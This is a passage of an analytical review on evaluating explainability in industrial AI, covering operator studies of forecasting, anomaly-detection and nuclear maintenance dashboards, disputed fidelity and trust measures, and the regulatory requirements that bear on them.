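Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, tested a dashboard with 14 control-room operators in Sweden, eight from mining and six from pulp production. For the mine, it forecast the copper concentration in flotation, which uses air bubbles to lift copper minerals out of a slurry. For the pulp mill, it forecast the Kappa value, which indicates how much lignin remains in the wood fibres after cooking. Both forecasts came from a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network for time series that calculates a weight for each input as it makes its forecast. The dashboard showed the forecast, its past accuracy, a matrix of the sensor weights, and graphs of the sensor readings.

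Safety rules kept the prototype out of the control room, so each operator sat in a separate room with two facilitators. The operator first described each part of the display aloud, before anyone had explained it. Then, in a forward simulation test, the facilitators covered a new forecast with paper, left the explanations visible, and asked the operator to point to where the forecast would go and say how far it would rise or fall. The study used interview questions and a five-point questionnaire to assess satisfaction. The paper reports neither the questionnaire scores nor how close the predictions were.

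Only two pulp and two mining operators used the explanations to predict the forecast. The others checked the sensors they normally look at and predicted the process itself. The paper reports that seven pulp and six mining operators did this task, which does not match its list of participants, but later mentions all eight mining operators doing it. On any of these counts, about three in ten operators used the explanations as intended.

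The four who did had also shown a better understanding of the explanations earlier in the session. For the others, Brorsson and colleagues suspect that the task was too familiar. Without a forecast, an operator has to judge where the process is heading, which operators do every day. The explanations also gave them little information, because the weights in this kind of network are never negative. A large weight shows that a sensor strongly affected the forecast, but not whether it raised or lowered the forecast.

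Scoring the predictions would have been difficult too. If the model correctly forecasts whether the Kappa value will rise or fall in 90% of cases, an operator who always judges the process correctly will match the model 90% of the time without looking at an explanation. Brorsson and colleagues recommend choosing the hidden forecasts so that half are right and half are wrong. The same operator would then match only half of them, while someone who had learned from the explanations how the model behaves could still do well.

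The task was a poor test of the explanations, but it exposed a fault in the display. All the mining operators struggled to find what they needed, and follow-up questions showed that the display left out sensors they normally consider. A deletion test could not have revealed this because it tests only the inputs a model already has.

### Misread charts

*Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024) analyses the interviews, apparently from the same 14 sessions, so the two papers count as one study. Most participants thought that the model would adjust the important inputs by itself to improve the results. A few believed that it could change the reagents in the flotation process or the cooking of the pulp. The operators seem to have assumed that the model worked like the automatic controls already in their plants. In a real disturbance, an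 operator who believed this might wait for a correction that the model would not make.

Operators with less knowledge of AI often read the importance scores as causes. Some could not understand why the Kappa value was important for forecasting itself. A high score for the Kappa value is normal in a forecasting model, because the latest measurement is often a good guide to the next one, but it does not help an operator who wants to know what is driving the Kappa value.

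Some operators also mistook the ranges showing the forecast's past accuracy for the limits they should keep the process within. Even after the facilitators corrected them, participants generally did not use the ranges to judge the forecast.

The mining model's inputs included an encoded day of the month, which puzzled the operators because it is not part of their process. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such variables may be inappropriate for users with little experience of machine learning. But hiding the day of the month could also keep an engineer from noticing a flaw in the model, as UNIST's filtered display could.

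They also argue that explanations highlighting the variables operators consider essential give operators a basis for judging predictions, even if the model's own reasoning differs, a position that favours plausibility over fidelity.

Neither paper tested whether the weights describe what the network relied on. This matters because some participants understood the matrix but disagreed with the model's priorities. Their disagreement may reflect a flaw in the model, a flaw in the explanation, or a useful pattern that operators do not normally use. Weights taken from inside a network do not necessarily show what it relied on, as the *ERASER* result for attention weights showed.

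### Ratings at Boxberg

The power station at Boxberg in Germany is closer to a safety-critical plant. *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, describes a dashboard for its 900-megawatt Unit Q, which a team of four or five operators monitors around the clock. The researchers used an autoencoder to detect anomalies and ran the dashboard offline on a ten-year archive of plant data.

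An operator selects a part of the plant, such as the coal pulverising system, and then an anomaly. A ring chart shows how much each sensor contributed to the anomaly, measured as the sum of its reconstruction errors while the anomaly lasted. Clicking on a sensor opens a graph of its actual readings next to the reconstructed ones, which represent normal behaviour. The dashboard also lists related alarms and marks past anomalies that had a similar pattern of errors. If a clogged mill caused an earlier one, for example, the operator might suspect the same cause again.

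In September 2023, the researchers presented the dashboard to a group of operators at a training centre and then interviewed five of them individually for about 15 minutes each. They included control-room operators and field operators, who go out to inspect and repair equipment. Their experience ranged from a few months to about 40 years. They rated each part of the dashboard from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful").

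All five gave the ring chart the top rating and said it would help them decide where to send a field operator. Most also gave the top rating to the graph of actual and normal readings, because finding a sensor's normal limits in their present system takes many manual steps. The list of related alarms also did well. The researchers had doubted its value because every alarm already appears in the control system, but operators have to search there for the relevant ones by hand.

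The interviews also uncovered practical problems. Newer field operators could not be expected to read the coded sensor names, so the researchers later added a decoder, along with a short text summary. The operators gave their ratings without seeing either addition. They also worried that if "chronic dissenters" always clicked the button for rejecting false alarms, the retrained system might stop showing genuine anomalies.

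Five interviews are often enough to find a common problem. If 30% of operators misread a chart, there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) that at least one of five will misread it. But five people are too few to measure approval. Even if the five were chosen at random and all approved, the approval rate among all operators could be as low as 55% at 95% confidence.

Dix and colleagues wanted the explanations to help operators decide whether an anomaly was genuine, but they did not ask operators to judge a mix of genuine and false anomalies, measure trust or test fidelity. The ring chart should describe the anomaly score accurately, but smearing could still make it highlight a healthy sensor. The graph of normal readings uses the same reconstruction, so it would also show that sensor departing from normal. An operator might mistake the agreement between the two charts for independent confirmation and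 send a colleague to the wrong machine.

### Why operators reacted differently

Feature importance did best at Boxberg, whereas Zhang and colleagues concluded that it was not enough by itself. These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Swedish operators also used the importance scores to choose which sensors to examine first, and might have rated them highly for that purpose. The facilitators discovered these operators' misunderstandings by asking them to describe an unfamiliar display. At Boxberg, the researchers presented the dashboard first and then asked how helpful it was, so operators there may have misread the ring chart without anyone noticing.

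The task probably also mattered. Someone investigating an anomaly in a coal mill can use a sensor's name to decide where to look. A pulp operator needs to know whether the Kappa value will leave its target range in a few hours and which adjustment would prevent this, and cannot learn either from a list of important sensors.

The scores also differed in how closely they matched operators' normal work. A large reconstruction error at Boxberg means that a reading is far from its expected value, which operators already look for as a sign of trouble. A weight inside a forecasting network has no equivalent in their normal work.

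The Swedish display was also harder to use. Operators had to find a sensor, remember its value and scroll to the next one, although their own control systems let them plot several variables together. Operators at Boxberg could go straight from a sensor's contribution to its graph.

These differences occurred together, so the studies cannot show which one mattered most. A better comparison would show the same operators both kinds of score for the same event. Before collecting ratings, the researchers would ask the operators what each score means and what they would check next.

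### Adding examples from the past

A later study at pulp mills changed the explanation to suit how operators work. In *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues first observed and interviewed ten operators at two Swedish plants between autumn 2022 and spring 2023. The hour-long sessions took place in the control room during shifts. When a process variable drifted, operators plotted related variables over up to the last eight hours. If they could not see the cause, they looked for a similar situation weeks, months or even a year earlier to see what had worked.

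The resulting prototype automates this search. An operator sets a target range, such as a Kappa value between 27 and 32, and the software finds the five most similar training examples with an outcome in that range. The researchers call these examples counterfactual explanations. The dashboard shows them with importance scores and lets operators plot several variables in one graph.

Five operators evaluated the prototype on site. They preferred having both kinds of explanation and liked the comparison with past data, but they struggled to tell how similar a past example was to the current situation. This could be a serious problem in practice, because an adjustment that worked last year might fail today if the wood or the production rate has changed.

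A past example is also weaker than a counterfactual tested on the model. It shows that a good outcome once followed a particular set of conditions, but not that the model would change its current forecast if the operator copied one of them. A tester could check this by putting the old setting into the current input and rerunning the model, though the real process might still respond differently from the forecast.

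The EXPLAIN guidebook describes a later dashboard for the flotation process with past examples, sensor graphs, an uncertainty band around the forecast and a choice of models. The guidebook does not list importance scores among the explanations. Operators found the sensor graphs more useful than the list of models, and not all of them understood the uncertainty band. The past examples could be confusing because the dashboard drew old trends on top of current data.

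The project has also led to working products. ITEA's *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries*, a summary by the programme that supported the project, reports that four prototypes reached technology readiness level 6 or higher, which normally means a demonstration in a realistic environment. Viking Analytics sells a vibration-monitoring tool, and the electronics manufacturer Prodrive uses a visual-inspection tool internally. In ITEA's *EXPLAIN brings explainable, trustworthy and human-centred AI to industry*, a programme manager at the mining company Boliden, who co-authored both 2024 papers on the Swedish operators, credits the project with "tangible results". ITEA's summary includes no figures on fidelity, trust or operators' decisions, so these products are evidence only of demand and technical maturity.

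### A display for nuclear maintenance staff

Idaho National Laboratory developed a display with PSEG Nuclear, a US utility, for staff who monitor equipment and diagnose faults. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes its use for the pumps that circulate cooling water. The display diagnoses faults such as waterbox fouling, in which debris restricts water flow. Users can choose LIME or SHAP to see which readings contributed to a diagnosis. In the published example, LIME gives the most weight to the rise in water temperature, which is above 14.59 degrees.

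The display also shows current readings, short-term forecasts, the model's confidence, and a chart comparing the selected reading with the training data. The designers wanted users to be able to check the model against other evidence, because nuclear staff do not normally base a decision on a single source. At the request of one intended user, the display shows several plant signals together by default instead of the LIME or SHAP chart.

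A separate novelty indicator warns users when the readings are unlike those in the training data. Walker and colleagues show that a model's stated confidence could badly mislead an operator in such cases. They trained models to predict a motor temperature at a nuclear plant, using only records with a water temperature rise of up to 15°F, and tested them on records with a larger rise. For one model, a random forest, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 43% of the test cases closest to the training data and in only 4% of the most distant ones.

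The researchers showed a simplified version of the display at a nuclear instrumentation conference in 2023 and received 32 survey responses. The table combines "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree".

| Survey question | Disagree | Neutral | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information to trust the recommendation | 0 | 5 | 27 |
| Importance chart makes the recommendation more comfortable to accept | 0 | 4 | 28 |
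| Comfortable deciding without fully understanding the algorithm | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Would trust the model over one's own conclusion | 9 | 16 | 7 |

Walker and colleagues conclude that the explanations encourage trust. However, every respondent saw the explanations, so the survey cannot show how much they would have trusted the display without them. The report's summary also suggests that people given enough information would be comfortable making decisions without understanding the algorithm. Yet 27 respondents thought the information sufficient for trust, and only 11 said they would be comfortable making such decisions. The researchers acknowledge that the respondents probably did not include the display's intended users.

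They propose a follow-up experiment in which participants decide in 12 scenarios whether to carry out maintenance or delay it. Participants would see the model's recommendation in only some scenarios. Since the rest of the display would stay the same, this would test the recommendation rather than the explanations. The experiment would mainly measure participants' confidence in their decisions, but also their speed and accuracy. Higher confidence would be an improvement only if the decisions were also right, so accuracy would be the better main measure.

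### Testing in a live control room

Researchers can get into control rooms. Besides the observations at the two pulp plants, *EXplainable AI Interfaces with (and for) Expert Operators* (Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with five operators, each lasting 30 to 40 minutes, in the control room of a Swedish paper mill. Letting an experimental display influence a running process is much harder. The EXPLAIN guidebook also reports that experienced operators are hard to recruit and that heavy workloads can leave them little time for trials.

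In interviews in these conditions, operators describe what they do on an ordinary day and how they expect to use a new tool. The Boxberg operators described a good shift as one with little or no activity, but said their work becomes far more complex when something goes wrong. A person who has 15 minutes to study a ring chart may use it differently, or not at all, when alarms are piling up.

A live trial would also need an unrealistic number of serious disturbances to show that explanations reduce mistakes. Suppose operators respond wrongly to 10% of disturbances, and explanations cut this to 5%. Researchers would need about 430 disturbances with explanations and 430 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Simulators can produce disturbances on demand. The Boxberg interviews took place at a centre with a power-plant simulator, where operators rated the dashboard but did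 not use it to diagnose a simulated fault.

Live use could still show whether operators keep consulting the explanations after the researchers leave. Hashmati and colleagues asked the paper-mill operators why the feedback feature had been unsuccessful in an explainable AI interface they had already used. Usage records from such a system could show when operators stopped opening the explanations and whether they did so after a series of wrong forecasts. Maintenance records could show whether the sensors highlighted in an explanation led operators to a real fault.

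## Why there is no standard measure

There is no standard measure partly because researchers have proposed so many. *Unifying VXAI*, the 2025 review of evaluation methods, found 362 publications that introduce or use measures that need no human participants, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. These groups cover seven qualities of an explanation, including its fidelity, brevity, stability and the computation it needs. The review also lists 30 earlier surveys, which divide the subject in different ways.

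Lists that include measures involving people are longer. In *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly report on a spring 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. One speaker, Timo Speith, had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI in 160 publications. His figure is preliminary, and it overstates the number of distinct qualities because it includes synonyms and overlapping terms.

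Some words also have several meanings. Velmurugan and colleagues compared existing taxonomies and found that one uses "completeness" for the number of cases an explanation covers, while another uses it for the amount of model behaviour the explanation describes. Sarpong and Commey use it to mean that the scores add up to the change in the model's output. "Faithfulness" causes more trouble, because one of the taxonomies uses it for agreement with prior knowledge, which is plausibility. A developer could truthfully report high "faithfulness" in that sense without comparing the explanation with the model.

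Speith found a similar ambiguity in "understanding", which can refer to the explanation, the output or the model. An operator may know how to read a chart of sensor scores and what the alarm means, but not when the model is likely to be wrong. A study that reports better understanding has to specify which of the three improved.

### How often researchers test explanations with people

Estimates of how many papers test explanations with people range from none to about a third.

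*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) began with 18,254 papers that a librarian helped find in Scopus, a large database of publications. A search of their titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" left 253. Three people scored each of these, and 128 had tested an explanation with people. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences. The last three rows of the table come from older, smaller surveys that Suh and colleagues cite.

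| Survey | Papers | Share tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 in Scopus | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2023–2024 | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 300 from leading AI conferences | about 20% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 on reinforcement learning | 32% |
| Miller and colleagues | 23 from a 2017 workshop | 0% |

The 0.7% figure is almost certainly too low. The second search omitted the phrase "user study", so a paper whose abstract used only that phrase would count as untested, and nobody read the 18,000 papers it excluded. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would leave the share at only 7%.

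The 11% is uncertain for a different reason. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). If the model wrongly answered "yes" 12% of the time, it would report user studies in about 12% of papers even if there were none. The errors probably aren't spread that evenly, but 25 answers are too few to tell. The same survey found that 56% of papers claimed to test fidelity. Errors of this size can't explain the gap between 11% and 56%, so machine-learning researchers do seem to test fidelity far more often than they test explanations with people.

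A user test does not guarantee good evidence either. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many used students, and some had only two or three experts. Some asked participants little more than whether they found an explanation explainable. Others compared the new method with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors.

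### Reviews of industrial work

Reviews limited to industry describe a similar lack of evaluation, though none covers exactly the plants and models at issue here. *Overview of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Prognostic and Health Management* (Nor, Pedapati and colleagues, 2021) covers 35 articles, selected from 3,048 database records, about detecting, diagnosing and forecasting equipment failures. Nor and colleagues concluded that both evaluation metrics and the human role needed more attention. One person did all the searching and selection. The review also left out research on process monitoring, which Nor and colleagues regard as concerning quality rather than equipment failure, so it provides little evidence about chemical-process faults like those in the Tennessee Eastman simulation.

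*Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024) shows how much evaluation varies within a single field. It summarises a study of vibration data that judged explanations by their plausibility and found that Grad-CAM highlighted the important features, LIME highlighted unimportant ones, and the results of LRP were hard to tell apart. Another study used several metrics on engine and battery data and also found Grad-CAM best for convolutional networks. A third applied three metrics to explanations of hard-drive failures and found that LIME and SHAP each had strengths. A maintenance engineer choosing a method could not combine these results, because the studies differ in their data, models and criteria.

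The survey also covers a few tests with people. The developers of one fault-diagnosis model tested its interpretability on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Such participants can show whether an explanation is readable, but not whether it would help a technician find the fault.

*Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed how people interact with AI across a wider range of industries, including healthcare and transport as well as energy. It found no agreed term for this interaction. The most common measures were subjective, such as users' perceptions, trust and attitudes. Since trust can rise while people accept more wrong advice, a system could meet a standard based on these measures and still make decisions worse.

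Much industrial work appears to skip evaluation. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports that researchers working with wafer maps usually train a strong classifier, attach an explanation method and display the heatmap. They typically offer no evidence of fidelity, or assert it from a few examples.

### Fidelity and trust on the same system

Trust does not reliably increase with fidelity, so the most useful study would measure both on the same industrial system. Several studies include part of such a test, and a complete one may exist in specialist journals or company reports.

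*Explainable Predictive Maintenance* summarises a study in which Upasane and colleagues built a fault-prediction system for water pumps from readable "if-then" rules. The rules are the model, so showing the ones it used gives an explanation with high fidelity by construction. Of the people surveyed, 80% agreed or strongly agreed that they trusted the system. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* calls this measurement of trust unusual for the field and credits the explanations for the result. But the 80% figure alone does not show how many people would have trusted the same predictions without explanations. Readability is also a concern, because an earlier version had 100 rules with six conditions each.

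The nuclear researchers at UNIST in South Korea tested the fidelity of their LRP scores but left testing with users for later work. *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, by Shin and Lee, describes a nuclear diagnosis model that shows operators how trustworthy each result is, so that they can judge when the model is wrong. A system designed to be trusted still needs a test of whether operators reject its errors. As recently as July 2026, Cho and Lee wrote in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* that there had been little discussion of how to present AI diagnoses to operators.

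Nguyen and colleagues came closer with their drone alerts. They measured trust and reliance, and they described a deletion test but did not report its result. They also asked participants how complete, coherent, clear and useful the explanations were, but an explanation can seem complete to a reader and still leave out an input that the model used. They measured trust with three parts of the Trust in Automation questionnaire, so their scores cannot be compared directly with those of a study that averages the whole questionnaire.

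The experiment with offensive tweets did measure both fidelity and trust, but it involved neither a plant nor operators.

The split may exist partly because different researchers do the two kinds of test. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which their survey did not cover. They also suspect that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slow and expensive. Either way, a control-room designer may choose an explanation method by its published fidelity score, then change what it displays. UNIST's display filter shows why the published score no longer applies after such a change.

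### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure such as electricity and gas supply, although the EU postponed them in 2026. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, read Article 13 as requiring high-risk systems to be transparent and interpretable. The article itself requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It specifies no metric, test procedure or pass mark for this.

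Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, is more relevant to control rooms. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. These requirements correspond roughly to appropriate reliance, but the article gives no method for measuring that either. Article 15 requires developers to declare how accurate a system is and which metrics they used. A buyer can therefore expect a figure for how often the diagnoses are right, but the Act does not require one for how well the explanations describe the model.

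Engineers in the process industry are used to more specific requirements. The standard IEC 61511 grades automatic safety functions, such as a shutdown that stops a reactor from overheating, by how often they may fail when needed. At the second of its four levels, a function that is rarely called on must fail on fewer than one in 100 demands. An engineer can estimate the probability of failure from the failure rates of the sensor, logic unit and valve, and the result has a direct meaning for the plant. No deletion score has such a meaning yet, because nobody knows how many more faults operators would diagnose correctly if the score improved from 0.5 to 0.4.

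*Artificial intelligence in process safety*, a review of AI in chemical and energy systems, lists regulatory ambiguity among the obstacles to wider use. It recommends research on explainable AI that an authority could certify, and on combining AI with functional safety standards such as IEC 61511. ISO and IEC have published a technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, but technical reports cannot impose requirements.

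Sweden's radiation safety authority, SSM (2025), concluded that it needed no specific further measures on AI in the short term. It plans to follow developments and spread knowledge among its staff, including those who inspect and license nuclear facilities. This approach is reasonable for a regulator with few applications to assess, but it puts no immediate pressure on developers to agree on a test.

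Compliance does not seem to be a strong motive for researchers and practitioners either. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods, only three named regulatory compliance as a goal, while 20 wanted to increase trust. Perhaps few or none of the respondents work in regulated plants, so the survey shows only that most current users have other priorities.

A legal requirement would encourage people to agree on a measure, but it would not make the measure valid, because developers could all comply with a badly designed test.

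### Measuring without a right answer

The most common reason given for the lack of a standard is that nobody knows the correct explanation of an opaque model. *Unifying VXAI* names this as a central difficulty, as do Seth and Sankarapu.

Engineers standardise other quantities that have no true value to check against, such as metal hardness, so the lack of a true value cannot fully explain why explainable AI has no standard measure. The Rockwell hardness test presses a point into the metal with a fixed force and measures the depth, while the Vickers test measures the width of the dent left by a diamond. Neither number is the "real" hardness, and converting between them is only approximate. The standards fix the shape of the point, the force and the timing. Engineers find the numbers useful because they have learned from long experience how they relate to wear and strength.

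Fidelity measures lack that connection. If a standards body fixed the number of inputs to remove and their replacement values, two laboratories would get the same score for the same model. But there would be no reason to prefer that test to another without studies linking its score to something that matters in a plant, such as whether engineers find a model's flaws.

The missing answer also encourages people to judge explanations by their own expectations. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) calls this a vicious cycle, since it can lead people to reject correct explanations of a model that works in an unexpected way. Of the 34 practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 compared explanations with expert knowledge, 12 used quantitative metrics and four ran user studies. Eight either did not evaluate fidelity or assumed it from their expectations. Fifteen said they did not know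 how to check an explanation's quality.

Disagreement between measures is a stronger obstacle to a single number, since one model can have three explanations that each score best on a different measure. The explanations also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which mathematical rules one prefers.

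Once a plant has chosen its question, however, some answers are wrong. For example, anyone can rerun the model to check whether the alarm would stop if one signal returned to normal. The rules matter when an explanation has to divide credit among signals that act together. Disagreement therefore rules out a single measure for all questions, but a specific question could still have a standard test.

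### Do different users need different measures?

Stumpf and colleagues argue that an evaluation can rarely satisfy all criteria at once and that priorities should depend on the context. For an operator with little time, a short explanation may matter more than a complete one.

This reason applies mostly to measures of usefulness, because whether an explanation describes the model does not depend on who reads it. But the reader's task does affect which fidelity test fits, as with the operator looking for a faulty instrument.

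Even some tests of usefulness could serve many plants. Stumpf and colleagues describe three levels of explanation based on situation awareness: what the AI system is doing, why it is doing it, and what it will do next or under other conditions. To measure the effect of explanations, they suggest the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which the experimenter freezes a simulation, hides the displays and asks the operator about the present and future state of the plant. The experimenter can check the answers against the simulator, so SAGAT, unlike a questionnaire about how aware someone feels, can show that an operator is confidently mistaken.

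The questions put to operators would differ between a pulp mill and a reactor, but the procedure could be the same. To test an explanation, the questions would have to cover the model as well as the plant, because an operator can know exactly what the plant is doing and still misunderstand the model. One question could be whether the model would still raise the alarm if the compressor load dropped.

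### Rare faults and few operators

Serious faults are rare, and *Artificial intelligence in process safety* describes incident data as sparse and biased. It also notes that algorithms are hard to validate under real plant conditions. These problems affect the setting of pass marks more than the choice of measures, because a tester can calculate a deletion score from one alarm but cannot show from a few alarms that explanations are reliable.

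Suppose a plant has recorded 20 cases of a particular fault, and the explanation passes a fidelity test in all of them. If the cases are representative, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. To show that it is below 1%, the tester would need 299 passes in a row. A simulator can generate enough cases, but the result then holds only for the faults and conditions simulated. Regulators could reasonably accept such a test as a minimum, because an explanation that fails on simulated faults is unlikely to do better on real ones.

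Many papers test explanations without any participants, even though students and online participants are easy to recruit. The shortage of operators, which was clear from the difficulty of getting displays into live control rooms, does not explain this. Researchers could also use these easier-to-recruit groups to develop a measure before asking operators to take part. For instance, a team could check whether different versions of a reliance test rank the same displays in the same order. Stumpf and colleagues report another speaker's observation that replication studies are scarce in explainable AI. Without them, nobody can tell whether a measure gives the same result twice.

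### A common number or a common procedure

Seth and Sankarapu argue for common metrics because studies that use different ones are hard to compare, so researchers cannot tell which methods are improving. Developers can also manipulate results by adjusting a test's many settings until a preferred method wins, or by optimising explanations for one metric without making them describe the model better. Regulators and risk managers who have to approve a system then cannot interpret the scores. Seth and Sankarapu want core metrics that resist manipulation, with benchmarks for each sector. Their examples are healthcare and finance, not process plants.

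Fixing the settings would prevent such adjustments, but it would make the metric easier to optimise for. If developers knew that the test replaced the top ten signals with zeros, they could design explanations around that change. Keeping some test cases secret would help prevent developers from memorising them, but not from exploiting a known weakness in the procedure.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to state what an explanation is for, make claims that a test could disprove, and evaluate whether people can act on the explanation. In their survey, 77% of papers proposed new methods but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. A common metric would not fix this, because researchers would be comparing methods with different or unstated goals.

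They also answer the objection that standards might emerge from practice, as deep learning succeeded before anyone could explain why it worked. They reply that deep learning's progress was clear because its predictions became measurably more accurate, and that explainable AI has no such sign of progress. Plants may be better placed than the field as a whole, since a training simulator can record whether operators diagnose faults correctly with different displays. That would give developers a result to improve even before they agreed on what a good explanation is.

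Sarpong and Commey propose standardising the report rather than the score. Researchers would use their ten-item checklist to state the assumptions behind an attribution, such as the replacement values and what it means for an input to be absent. This takes little effort and would help a reader see, for example, that two versions of SHAP were used to answer different questions, but it would not show a safety assessor whether an explanation is good enough.

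The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Seth and Sankarapu want metrics that adapt to each use, and Moshkovitz and colleagues consider fidelity necessary for most explanations that claim to describe a model. Stumpf and colleagues recommend checking fidelity first and then running user studies, which either side could accept. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone can set a meaningful pass mark now. No published study has tied a fidelity score to fewer operator errors in a plant, so any threshold would be arbitrary, and a vendor could present passing it as proof of safety.

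Clear reporting alone would not make fidelity results comparable. Two Korean teams ran deletion tests on nuclear diagnosis models. The team at UNIST replaced the deleted inputs with fault-free readings, while the team at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute replaced them with zeros. Both teams reported this clearly, but a reader still cannot tell which team's explanations have higher fidelity.

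The teams would need to run their methods on the same model and simulated events, using the same replacement values. Building this benchmark for one sector and one question would be a much smaller task than agreeing on a universal measure. If operators on a simulator then made fewer mistakes with the higher-scoring explanations, regulators would have a first basis for setting a pass mark.
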